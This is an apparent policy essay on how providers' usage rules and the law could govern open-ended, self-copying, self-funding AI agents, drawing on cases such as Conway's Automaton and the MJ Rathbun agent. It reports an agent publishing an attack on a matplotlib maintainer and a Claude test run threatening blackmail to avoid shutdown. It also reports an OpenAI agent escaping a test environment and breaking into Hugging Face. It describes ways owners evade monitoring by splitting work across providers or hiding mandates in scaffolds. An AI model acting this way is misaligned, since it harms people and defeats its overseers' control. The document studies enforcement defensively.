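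An automaton with plenty of credit uses one of the best available models. When credit runs low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks. In the "critical" state, it uses the model as little as possible and looks for "any path to revenue". It stops when its balance reaches zero.

The agent is therefore running on a weaker model when it is nearly out of money and has the strongest reason to cheat. That model may be worse at recognizing a scam or following its rules.

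An automaton that does well can copy itself. It rents another machine, puts money in a new wallet, writes a genesis prompt for the copy and starts it. According to *Web 4.0, perhaps the narrative most needed by cryptocurrency* (Cookie, 2026), Wen also intends a copy to send part of its earnings to its parent. An automaton can also edit its own code while it runs, though it logs each change and is supposed to leave certain files alone.

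The goal of paying its own bills becomes open-ended when an automaton can copy itself. Suppose an automaton earns $12 a day and spends $10, and starting a copy costs $60. It can afford a copy every 30 days. If every copy does equally well, there are two agents after a month, four after two months and 4,096 after a year, and together they spend about $41,000 a day on computing. In practice, the agents would soon compete with one another for the same customers, but the design sets no limit on the number of copies.

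### Three laws and a usage policy

Conway Research gives every automaton three laws in order of priority, and its copies inherit them. The first forbids harming people physically, financially or psychologically. It also bans malicious code, fraud, theft and breaking into other systems, and requires the agent not to act when it is unsure whether an action is harmful. The second requires the agent to earn its existence through honest work and to "Accept death rather than violate Law One." The third forbids deception and gives the creator the right to audit everything, but doesn't require the agent to obey strangers.

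These laws resemble a provider's usage policy. The bans on fraud, spam and hacking closely match Anthropic's, and "Never deny what you are" would forbid an automaton from claiming to be human. The instruction not to act when in doubt is stricter than most provider requirements.

The three laws also leave out some of the providers' requirements. Anthropic, for example, would require human review if an automaton screened tenants, but the laws don't mention it. The creator may audit the agent but doesn't have to. Neither the laws nor the providers' policies limit how much money an agent can have or how many copies of itself it can make.

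The laws also work only to the extent that the model follows them. The software blocks the agent from editing the file that contains them, but anyone can download the code, delete the laws and start an automaton without them. A model provider can at least enforce its usage policy by closing a customer's account.

ChaosGPT and Automaton therefore pose different problems for enforcement. ChaosGPT's owner openly stated a forbidden purpose, so a provider could have banned the account for the goal alone, no matter how weak the agent was. A typical automaton's purpose is to do honest work and stay in business. Its owner would break no obvious rule until the agent did something like spam someone or make a decision that required human review. Yet Automaton's design is much closer to what people fear from an open-ended maximizing agent, because an automaton with more money can buy more computing and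 run more copies of itself.

### Who held the accounts with the model companies

Conway Research offered its agents Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Agents could pay in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The project advertised "No human account setup required."

Someone still needed an account to give the agents access to the models. *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment*, an anonymous post on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange OKX, explains the arrangement most clearly. The automaton's code is open, but its requests go through a closed server that Conway runs. That server holds the API keys for the models and charges the agents for using them.

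If the post is right, Conway was the API customer and the automatons' creators were Conway's end users. Anthropic or OpenAI would have received the requests under the name of Conway or another reseller that supplied it. Neither Conway's description nor the post establishes whether the model companies had agreed to this. Under OpenAI's November 2026 rule on intermediaries, a service like Conway's would probably need approval.

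Creators also had to provide the initial funds. Users of Conway's terminal software, which gives other agents access to the same services, are told to send USDC, a dollar stablecoin, to a "creator wallet" before they begin.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, pointed out that the agents weren't truly autonomous because their models still came from centralized companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, Cookie reports. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on both technologies, likewise argues that a wallet lets an agent pay without asking for approval, but whoever operates the model or the servers can still shut the agent down. The company that issues USDC can also freeze the coins at a particular wallet address.

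Buterin's larger objection was to the goal itself. According to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026), he told Wen that lengthening the "feedback distance between humans and AIs" was bad for the world. He expected it to produce junk content now and to raise the risk of an irreversible disaster once AI became powerful. Wen responds in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) that people should build such agents in the open, where others can watch how they develop.

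Providers could have recognized the automatons fairly easily, because the software sends the model the agent's identity, credit balance and survival tier on every turn. These details also make it easier to link one agent's requests together. A home-made scaffold might reveal less. But to act against these agents, a provider would still have needed a rule they had broken, and no provider appears to have announced any action against Conway.

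### Did the agents earn anything?

Wen said in the TBPN interview, two days after the announcement, that thousands of automatons were already checking GitHub for new versions of their software. He was vague about their earnings, saying that agents with a profitable strategy wouldn't advertise it. He also said he was loading $1,000 of server credits at a time, the agents were using them up within minutes, and he had reached the limit on his personal credit cards.

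A count of agents checking for updates doesn't show how many earned anything. The credit cards suggest that Wen paid for much of the computing himself, at least in the first days.

In *Surviving as an AI Agent* (Tiphis), an automaton called Fortune Cat reports that it had run for more than 230 hours, had about $7.61 in credits left, and had started 371 worker agents, all of which had since stopped. It recommends writing articles for tips but doesn't say how much it earned. It usually ran on MiniMax M2.5, and it claims that switching from GPT-4 to smaller models cuts costs by about 90%. OpenAI's usage policy no longer applies to an agent that switches to MiniMax's model to save money.

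Three reports give fuller figures for agents outside Conway. *150 Sessions, 14 Platforms, $0 Revenue* (Aurora, 2026) is an agent's report on itself. *I Ran an AI Agent 24/7 for 55 Days* (feralghost, 2026) is by the owner of a Claude agent that had to build an online audience. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* (samiopenlife) contains a third agent's accounts.

| Report | Running time | Cost | Result |
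|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 4 days | About $150 | No revenue, and one bounty paid in speculative tokens |
| feralghost | 55 days | $115 a month | 104 videos, 8,600 views, 4 subscribers |
| samiopenlife | 79 days | $2,370 | $50 |

The third agent spent $30 a day and earned about 63 cents. A freelance site rejected all its bids, and another site limited how often the agent could post. The agent reported that all five of its ways of making money had failed within 40 days.

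These reports are a small and unreliable sample. Models wrote some of them and could have made up details. As Wen said, anyone whose agent was making good money would have had a reason to keep quiet. Newer models have also since overtaken the ones these agents ran on in early 2026.

Anthropic had more success with a shop run by its own agent, Claudius. In the first phase, Claudius gave away too many items and offered too many discounts. Anthropic then added a second agent as chief executive, Seymour, which cut the number of discounts by about 80%. The shop started to make money, though Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of Seymour, which tripled the number of refunds. Claudius also had advantages that an automaton lacks, since a large company owns it and supplies its model.

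### What self-sufficiency would take

*Self-Sovereign Agent*, a 2026 paper by Qu, Zhao and colleagues at the National University of Singapore and the University of California, Berkeley, defines a self-sovereign agent as an AI system that can keep itself running without continuing human help. The paper describes four levels. At the first, a person pays for everything and can shut the agent down by cutting off its accounts. At the second, the agent covers its own costs but still depends on one host. At the third, it can start copies elsewhere. At the fourth, it can also change its methods when platforms or markets change.

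An agent can reach the second level only if its expected revenue covers the cost of model calls, outside tools, rented machines, transaction fees, and failed attempts. The samiopenlife agent covered about 2% of its spending. Automaton's software was designed for the fourth level, but there is no good public evidence that its agents reliably reached the second.

Qu and colleagues are fairly optimistic about the economics. They cite benchmarks in which agents could earn enough to cover their costs on a range of tasks, and a LinkedIn post about an agent that made roughly $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts, or about 10 cents each. But they acknowledge that benchmarks usually test one isolated task at a time, while a business has to find customers and keep going. The best 2025 result on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects that they also cite, was only 2.5%, although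 models have improved a great deal since then.

Agents also face websites that check identities, set puzzles meant to exclude bots, and ban automated accounts. Strangers can trick an agent into sending them its money by planting instructions in a web page or an email. A strategy that earns money one month may earn none the next. Earlier agents with wallets mostly depended on issuing meme coins, joke cryptocurrencies whose value comes from attention, so a single change in a platform's rules could end their income.

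Under the test Qu and colleagues propose for the third level, agents persist when they start new copies faster than others shut the old ones down. For example, if each copy starts another every 30 days on average, their number grows if copies last 40 days, but they die out if copies last only 20.

That test works best when each shutdown is a separate event. Copies that get their models through the same server could all lose access at once, however quickly they had been multiplying. An automaton could then switch to another company's model only if Conway or another service offered one. OpenRouter and other services already sell access to models for cryptocurrency, so the agents would have alternatives. Qu and colleagues, who list these services, conclude that central control can make such agents rarer but can't eliminate them.

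They also warn that an agent rewarded for steady income may drift into spam or fraud if these pay better than honest work, even if its creator never intended this. They think good alignment training would make this less likely but wouldn't rule it out. The agent's original goal is permitted, but providers' classifiers already screen for spam and fraud, so a provider at least has a way to detect the drift.

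### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, closed the proposal, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking him as prejudiced (Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*). The post also accused him of "gatekeeping", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

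Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions. He had also reserved this task for beginners who wanted to learn. At first nobody claimed ownership of the agent, and he complained of "zero traceability". According to the activity records on his website, The Shamblog, the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack about eight hours in.

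The operator later came forward anonymously. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the free agent program, and its job was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. The job had no end point, but it didn't direct the agent to gain as much as possible. The operator rarely supervised the agent. When it reported a comment from someone, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me", much as a scaffold replies "keep going" to every message.

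The agent also had a personality file, which The Shamblog reproduces. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down when it was right. It banned two things, being obnoxious and leaking private information, and added, "Everything else is fair game."

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that no agent was involved. In an anonymous statement, the operator denies having read the post before it went up, but nobody can verify this.

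The operator also said the agent switched among models from several companies, so that no one company could see everything it was doing. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports the same arrangement. A personal attack like this one would probably break most providers' harassment rules. But the company whose model wrote the post may have received only rejected code and a request for a reply, while another company's model handled the research or publishing.

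Shambaugh couldn't tell which provider to contact, because the post didn't show which company's model had written it. He eventually asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account went inactive. The operator had left it running for six days after the attack.

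## How far enforcement could reach open-ended maximizing agents

Providers have cut off customers over politics, weapons, hacking and subscription logins. The last column of this table shows whether an agent's autonomy or open-ended goal was itself the violation.

| Case | Rule invoked | What exposed the customer | Action taken | Was autonomy or an unlimited goal the violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
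| Project December, 2021 | No rule named in public; OpenAI wanted limits and monitoring | Press coverage, then the developer's request for a larger quota | OpenAI ended access | No |
| ChaosGPT, 2023 | None | The owner's own video | None announced by OpenAI | No |
| Dean.Bot, 2024 | Bans on campaigning and impersonation | Probably press coverage | OpenAI removed the developer's account | No |
| Voice-controlled rifle, 2025 | Ban on harming people, including with weapons | OpenAI says it found the project itself | OpenAI cut off access | No |
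| FoloToy's bear, 2025 | No rule named | A consumer group's tests | OpenAI suspended the developer | No |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Ban on hacking | Anthropic's detection systems | Anthropic banned the accounts | No |
| Chinese AI labs, 2026 | Bans on distillation and false accounts | Repeated prompts, shared payment methods, metadata | Anthropic banned the accounts, and several labs returned | No |
| OpenClaw users, 2026 | Limits on the subscription login | An automatic check of the login | Anthropic blocked the logins | No |
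| The Pentagon, 2025–2026 | Contract limits on surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare | No known breach | Anthropic refused to drop the limits | One limit concerned autonomy, but nobody had broken it |
| Automaton, 2026 | None | A public launch | None announced | No |
| MJ Rathbun, 2026 | None known | The victim's blog | None known from a provider | No |

In the cases where a provider acted against a customer, it would have had the same grounds even if a person had approved every step. Anthropic and OpenAI both have rules that make it a violation to leave certain decisions without human review, but none of these cases depended on those rules. There is still no public example of either company establishing that a customer skipped a required review.

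The current rules have quite different effects on different open-ended mandates.

### A trading agent that maximizes its firm's returns

Suppose a small investment firm gives an agent $2 million of the firm's own money and tells it to earn the highest return it can, indefinitely.

Anthropic requires review of personalized recommendations to buy or sell specific investments, but its high-risk requirements are meant to protect individuals. Here the money belongs to a firm, so the exemption for business operations probably applies. The agent could then trade all day without a reviewer, borrow to make larger bets and reinvest everything it earned. Whether the exemption applies is less clear if the firm is one person trading their savings.

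Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, a help page with examples, prohibits "unauthorized, illegal, or fraudulent financial transactions" and mentions brokerage and investment advice. A firm that has authorized an agent to trade the firm's own money is doing none of these things, but it might be if the agent started managing other people's money without a licence.

Under OpenAI's policy, someone should review a trade if it materially affects a person's consequential interests. If the $2 million is most of what three partners own, a large trade probably does. At a big bank, it would be hard to name a person whom any one trade affects. OpenAI also bans real-money gambling, and an agent looking for the highest return may find it in a betting market. The policy doesn't say whether a prediction market, where people trade contracts on future events, counts as gambling.

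Other violations depend on how the agent makes its money. It might learn to place large orders and cancel them before anyone can accept, which moves the price and is illegal in many countries. It might spread a false rumour about a company whose shares it has bet against. Both would break Anthropic's policy, but losing the whole $2 million on lawful trades would not.

### A landlord's agent that maximizes income

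A landlord with 400 apartments tells an agent to maximize rental income and lets it set rents and file for eviction. Both companies restrict this mandate more than the trading one.

Anthropic requires a qualified person to review any decision to end a tenancy or start an eviction, and the landlord must tell the tenant that AI played a part. However, its exemption for fixed rules leaves a large gap. If a landlord decides in advance to evict everyone who is 60 days behind on rent, the agent can file those cases by itself because it exercises no judgment about individual tenants. OpenAI has no such exemption, and an eviction filing is a submission that affects someone's housing.

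Anthropic's housing rule covers applications, terminations, evictions and foreclosures, but it doesn't mention rent. An agent could therefore raise a current tenant's rent from $1,500 to $2,400 without review, although evicting the same tenant would require review. A steep enough increase would force the tenant out just as an eviction would. OpenAI's broader wording probably covers the increase.

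Even where review applies, it limits individual decisions but not the agent's goal. For example, a qualified reviewer who shares the landlord's goal can approve 30 lawful evictions a month.

Some violations occur only when the agent acts, such as when it harasses tenants until they leave or treats them worse because of their race. Pricing is harder to judge. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites a study of German petrol stations whose pricing algorithms colluded to raise margins. Agents working for rival landlords might do the same without being told to. Neither usage policy mentions this, so a provider would have to rely on its general ban on illegal conduct. But competition law often requires an agreement between the companies, which may not exist.

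### An agent told to gain followers

Suppose the phone-case shop tells its agent to gain as many social media followers as possible. The agent can post a hundred times a day, test which pictures work best, buy advertising and answer comments. Anthropic's policy requires it to disclose that it is an AI when it communicates directly with the public.

Anthropic and OpenAI both ban the obvious shortcuts for gaining followers. Anthropic bans fake personas, and its help page also prohibits "click farming or artificial engagement" and running multiple accounts to get around a platform's safeguards. OpenAI bans spam, deceit and impersonation. These shortcuts are among the cheapest ways to gain followers, so an agent whose only goal is a higher follower count has a strong incentive to use them. But banning that goal would also affect nearly every marketing department.

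The policies deal mostly with deception and abuse. If an agent trying to gain followers finds that sneering at rival brands brings in three times as many, it can continue as long as its posts are honest and don't become harassment. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. A company tells an agent to stop customers from cancelling, and the agent finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates until it is harassing people. The company never asked for harassment, and it would be hard to identify the first message that broke a rule.

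Whether some kinds of content are allowed depends on the provider. If the agent took up political campaigning because it attracted the most followers, it would violate OpenAI's policy but not necessarily Anthropic's.

### An agent told to earn, copy itself and never stop

Neither policy bans this goal, the copying or the lack of an end point, but the policies restrict how the copies get access to a model. Anthropic prohibits automated account creation, so a copy can't sign itself up for Claude. If all the copies use their owner's API key, one ban cuts them all off from Claude. If they buy access through a reseller, the reseller needs permission from the company that provides the model. An owner who follows the rules could still run 4,000 copies, but they would all depend on a handful of accounts.

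The owner's control over the money depends on the design. Qu and colleagues describe two versions. In one, all the copies share a wallet with the developer, who can stop them by withdrawing the funds. In the other, each copy has its own wallet and keeps what it earns. Neither provider requires the shared wallet, which makes the copies easier to stop.

The human-review rules would apply if the agent hired people, but not if it rented servers. Qu and colleagues point to RentaHuman, a platform where agents can hire people for physical tasks. An agent that ranked applicants or set a worker's pay would need a human reviewer under Anthropic's rules, and almost certainly under OpenAI's.

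The instruction never to stop is permissible even though it gives the agent a reason to resist being shut down. In an Anthropic experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, Claude worked in a simulated company with a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. It learned from emails that the company planned to shut it down, reasoned that it couldn't pursue the goal while offline, and threatened to reveal someone's personal information unless the company cancelled the shutdown. Blackmailing a real person would violate both policies, but only once the agent tried it.

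Anthropic's advice on building agents is stricter than its usage policy. *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* recommends that humans keep control over how agents pursue their goals, especially before high-stakes decisions. In its example, an agent finds that a company is overspending on software, and the company would probably want to approve any cancellations before the agent makes them. The framework is a set of principles, and a customer who ignores it doesn't thereby break the usage policy.

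### How many flags would be right?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of a provider's 1,000,000 agents have open-ended maximizing mandates, and that a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 95 agents correctly and 9,999 wrongly. If the provider banned every customer flagged, it would shut down about 105 ordinary agents for each maximizing one.

Human review would help a lot. If a reviewer confirmed 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the wrong ones, about 86 correct flags and 100 wrong ones would remain, so more than half of the confirmed flags would still be wrong. A second, equally accurate reviewer whose mistakes were independent of the first's would leave about 77 correct flags and one wrong one. At 20 minutes per flag, the first round of review would take about 3,400 hours, or a month's work for 21 people.

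A narrower rule would take less work to enforce. Suppose it applied only to agents that can spend more than $10,000 without approval and start their own servers, and that there were 5,000 such agents, including 80 of the 100. The same detector would correctly flag 76 of those 80 and wrongly flag 49 others, and one person could review all 125 in about a week.

| Approach | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share correct |
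|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Detector and one review | 86 | 100 | 46% |
| Detector and two independent reviews | 77 | 1 | 99% |
| Detector on 5,000 high-spending agents | 76 | 49 | 61% |
| Detector when half the owners hide the mandate | 48 | 9,999 | 0.5% |

The narrower rule probably wouldn't work quite this well. Agents with large budgets resemble one another more than they resemble a calendar assistant, so the detector would make more mistakes among them. With a 10% false-alarm rate, only 13% of its flags would be correct. The rule would also miss an agent whose budget started at $500 and later grew, unless the provider kept checking which agents had passed the spending threshold. The provider would first have to learn what each agent can spend, which API requests often don't show.

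The result also depends heavily on how common such mandates are. If 10,000 of the million agents had one, nearly half of the detector's flags would be correct even before review. But the mandate would then be fairly ordinary, and a provider would find a ban harder to justify.

A false alarm does far less damage if the provider monitors the account more closely instead of closing it. Closer monitoring is also more defensible when the flag is correct, because current policies permit an open-ended maximizing mandate.

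### When the model sees only small tasks

The last row of the table assumes that half the owners keep the mandate in the scaffold. The detector then flags these agents no more often than ordinary ones. Review doesn't solve this, because the reviewer reads the same harmless requests as the detector.

Law doesn't make enforcement technically easier. Gardhouse and colleagues examined the safeguards in the EU's code of practice for the largest AI models and concluded that measures such as content filters and refusals work best against a single harmful request and are far less effective when the harm comes from a long series of actions that each look innocent.

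Hiding the mandate has a drawback for the owner, because the provider's model can't decide well what the agent should do next if it doesn't know the goal. The owner can write the strategy into ordinary code, but that code won't adapt much when the market changes. Or a second model, perhaps on the owner's own computer, can do the planning and send only individual tasks to the provider, but then the plan is limited by how good that second model is.

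### Tracing an agent from the damage it does

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect a victim's evidence with the provider's account records.

An authorized body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, plants a distinctive signal called a canary where the agent will read it. A cheated supplier's bank might include the made-up reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a reply to the phone-case agent. The agent's scaffold passes the message to the model, so the code ends up in the provider's logs. The investigator then asks the provider to search the logs from a short period for the code, and the provider finds the account.

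A suspicious owner could remove the code by having the scaffold rewrite every incoming message. To counter this, Chocron and colleagues use canaries made of information the agent needs to respond properly, such as an unusual combination of topic and tone in a phone call. They report that simple codes gave near-perfect detection when the owner wasn't trying to evade detection, and that the subtler canaries still worked when messages were rewritten.

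The method wouldn't require monitoring everyone all the time, which is an advantage over registering every agent. But it works only if the provider has kept the logs, so zero data retention could defeat it. The investigator must also be able to get some input to the agent and know which providers to ask.

The agent also has to do something alarming before enforcement can begin. In 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed strange activity in its test. According to Chocron and colleagues, the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI as the source, and the source was identified only when the two investigations connected. Canaries might have shortened that search but couldn't have prevented the break-in.

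### Declared goals and spending limits

A provider could require customers to declare the goal and budget of any agent that runs with little supervision. If a shop declared a limit of $500 a day and its agent then tried to rent 40 servers, the provider would have a clear violation to act on, even though renting servers is harmless in itself.

The declared goal is the weaker part of this proposal because an owner can write "run a profitable shop" on the form and put a different goal in the scaffold. Most honest owners would write something just as vague. A spending limit is easier to check and works whatever the agent's goal is.

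*Policy Cards* (2025) shows how software could enforce such limits. In its banking example, an agent may pay up to 2,000 on its own if it has paid the recipient before and the payment passes several risk checks. A payment of 1,000 or more to a new recipient goes to a higher authority, and software blocks any payment that matches a sanctions list. Another check is triggered by more than three payments in an hour. An agent could follow these rules and still spend 144,000 a day by making three payments of 2,000 every hour, so an open-ended agent would also need a cap on its total spending.

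A spending rule modelled on Anthropic's machinery controls would put the limit at the bank or payment company, where the agent couldn't change it.

The main objection is that a fixed cap could burden lawful businesses. A trading firm may need to move millions in a minute, and the cap could make it miss the trade or expose it to a loss. The provider would also learn a great deal about its customers' finances. But the agent would need approval only when it reached the limit, so a cap would avoid most of the friction that Anthropic expects from requiring approval for every action.

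### Identity checks and agent identifiers

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes a process called Know Your Agent, similar to the requirement that banks know who their customers are. It would establish who operates an agent, which person or company is ultimately responsible for it, what it can do, which accounts and keys it holds, what it may spend, and who can pause it. The checks would continue after launch, because an agent can change its tools or model provider.

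Identity checks make a ban harder to evade and give an injured supplier someone to sue. But a provider learns little from them about what an agent has been told to do, so the honest owner of a maximizing agent would pass easily. Dishonest owners could cheat, as unauthorized resellers of Claude already do.

An agent identifier is a label that stays with an agent as it moves between services. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes a container for information about a particular agent, which could include a link to its owner and certificates about its behaviour. Some of the necessary technology exists. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists Microsoft's Entra Agent ID and A2A, a standard that lets agents exchange messages and tasks. The Linux Foundation released version 1.0 of A2A in March 2026, with a format for "agent cards" that describe an agent to others.

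If all of an agent's requests carried the same identifier, a provider could link them into one session, and two providers could discover that they were each handling part of the same agent's work. That would help against owners like the one behind MJ Rathbun, who switched between several companies' models. But it works only if owners attach the identifier honestly, and an owner who wants to hide can give each job a new one.

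Privacy is the most serious objection to both proposals. If an identifier followed an agent everywhere, whoever held the records would have a detailed history of the owner's business. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that linking an agent to a legal identity doesn't require publishing it, so a trusted body could keep the name and disclose it only for a good reason. That reduces the danger, but people would still have to trust that body.

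*KYA* (2026), which presents open-source software for scoring and restricting agents, acknowledges that someone could use such a system to spy on operators or shut out legitimate agents. It also warns of "compliance theatre" that satisfies auditors without making agents safer. Its risk weights come from expert judgment and governance literature, and nobody has calibrated them against real incidents, so a small firm could reasonably question a bad score for its agent.

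### Review before launch

OpenAI's old application review could return in a narrower form. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that an independent body issue autonomy certificates to developers so that others know how an agent behaves. A reviewer could examine when an agent stops for approval without guessing how capable it is.

Review before launch could catch a dangerous setup before it hurt anyone. A reviewer who saw that an agent had a payment account, permission to rent servers and a scaffold that never stops could ask the owner to add a budget and an off switch. Both would be much easier to add then than after the agent had made hundreds of copies of itself.

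The cost depends on how many agents need a review. If 10,000 agents a year needed a two-hour review, the work would occupy about ten full-time employees, which a large provider could easily afford. Reviewing all million agents would take about a thousand employees. Delays would also hurt lawful firms, especially small ones that can't pay staff while they wait.

The bigger weakness is that an owner can pass the review and then change the mandate in a few seconds. Requiring a new review for every change would be too burdensome for customers who update their software daily. Certifying the scaffold might work better. Thousands of people run the same agent program, so one certificate could confirm for all of them that the program enforces a spending limit and stops when told. Owners who modified the program would lose the certificate, but many wouldn't bother to modify it.

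### Customers who move elsewhere

Any of these rules could drive customers to a competitor if complying is burdensome. A two-week wait or a demand for trading records might be enough, but a five-minute form probably wouldn't be. If a customer left, the provider would lose the revenue and could no longer monitor the agent, which would keep running on another model.

An agent that moves to a rival provider may still be within some company's reach. Chocron and colleagues note that even open-weight models, which anyone can download, often run on a hosting company's servers under a customer account. That company can search its logs and close the account. If the owner runs the model on their own hardware, no provider has logs of the agent's activity, and the researchers' method doesn't cover that case.

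Running an agent elsewhere can be cheap. Qu and colleagues report that one Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, costs roughly a dollar an hour to operate, or about $720 a month if run continuously. An agent that writes product descriptions could switch and lose little, but one competing with other traders may need the best model its owner can get. Chocron and colleagues argue that convenience and capability keep even criminals on hosted services.

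A strict provider would mostly lose the maximizing agents that don't need its strongest models. That is a reasonable trade-off if those agents are the less dangerous ones, but it also means the rule protects fewer people than a reader of its policy would expect.

Rules enforced outside the model's API are harder to escape by switching models. Qu and colleagues suggest that companies and governments watch for unusual automated purchases of computing power and make fully automated participation more expensive. A server company could notice an account that doubled the number of machines it rented every month, whichever model the agent used. A successful start-up could grow at the same rate, so this check would also produce false alarms.

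### What the law adds

The European Union's AI Act has no rule against open-ended goals either. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, most agents are AI systems under the Act, but most of its substantive duties apply only to high-risk ones. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or is intended for use in one of eight listed areas, such as education or justice.

The four mandates fit this list poorly. It doesn't include trading a firm's own money, gaining followers, or evicting private tenants as such. The self-copying agent would come closest if it started hiring people, because employment is on the list. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies therefore protect a tenant facing eviction in a way that the Act's high-risk rules may not.

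General-purpose agents aren't intended for any one use. Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, such a system counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the instructions show that those uses are feasible and foreseeable. A customer who repurposes a general system for a high-risk use legally becomes its provider and takes on the heavier duties.

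EU lawmakers have postponed those duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Even then, a customer who merely uses a high-risk agent will have fairly light obligations, such as following the instructions, keeping logs and monitoring the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues find this concerning because the customer chooses the agent's tools and permissions and may have the most control over it.

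The Act puts more pressure on the companies that make the most powerful models. They must assess and reduce systemic risks. Companies that follow a voluntary code of practice are presumed to comply, and the code lists loss of control among four risks they must always consider. They have to test models inside scaffolds with tools, which could mean giving an agent a long task and checking whether it starts pursuing the goal in harmful ways. If the risk is unacceptable, they have to restrict the model or withhold it.

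This could make a model less willing to carry out a reckless mandate. The code also covers a model that copies itself out of its maker's control, but an automaton copies only its scaffold and keeps calling the same model through the API. Gardhouse and colleagues write that once a customer has access, the code's access controls cannot influence how the customer builds the model into an agent.

Liability is even less settled. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents, and that the AI Act doesn't assign responsibility when an agent acts outside its assigned task. The United States has no federal law on AI identity. But ordinary law still applies to the people involved. Qu and colleagues note that in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability suit over a teenager's suicide to proceed against a chatbot's developers.

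Unlike a usage policy, the law can compensate a supplier who never had a contract with the provider, and it applies to an owner who runs an open-weight model at home. A court can also order a payment company to freeze money, which could stop a self-funding agent that had switched to a new model. But courts are slow, while a provider can close an account in minutes, and if an agent's owner is anonymous or has disappeared, there is nobody obvious to sue.

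Qu and colleagues consider giving such an agent a limited legal identity, somewhat like a company's, so that a court could fine it or require it to carry insurance. They worry that owners would try to escape liability by blaming the agent for harm they had planned. They would let courts seize the agent's funds but also hold the people who launched it or profited from it liable, especially if those people had left out required safeguards.
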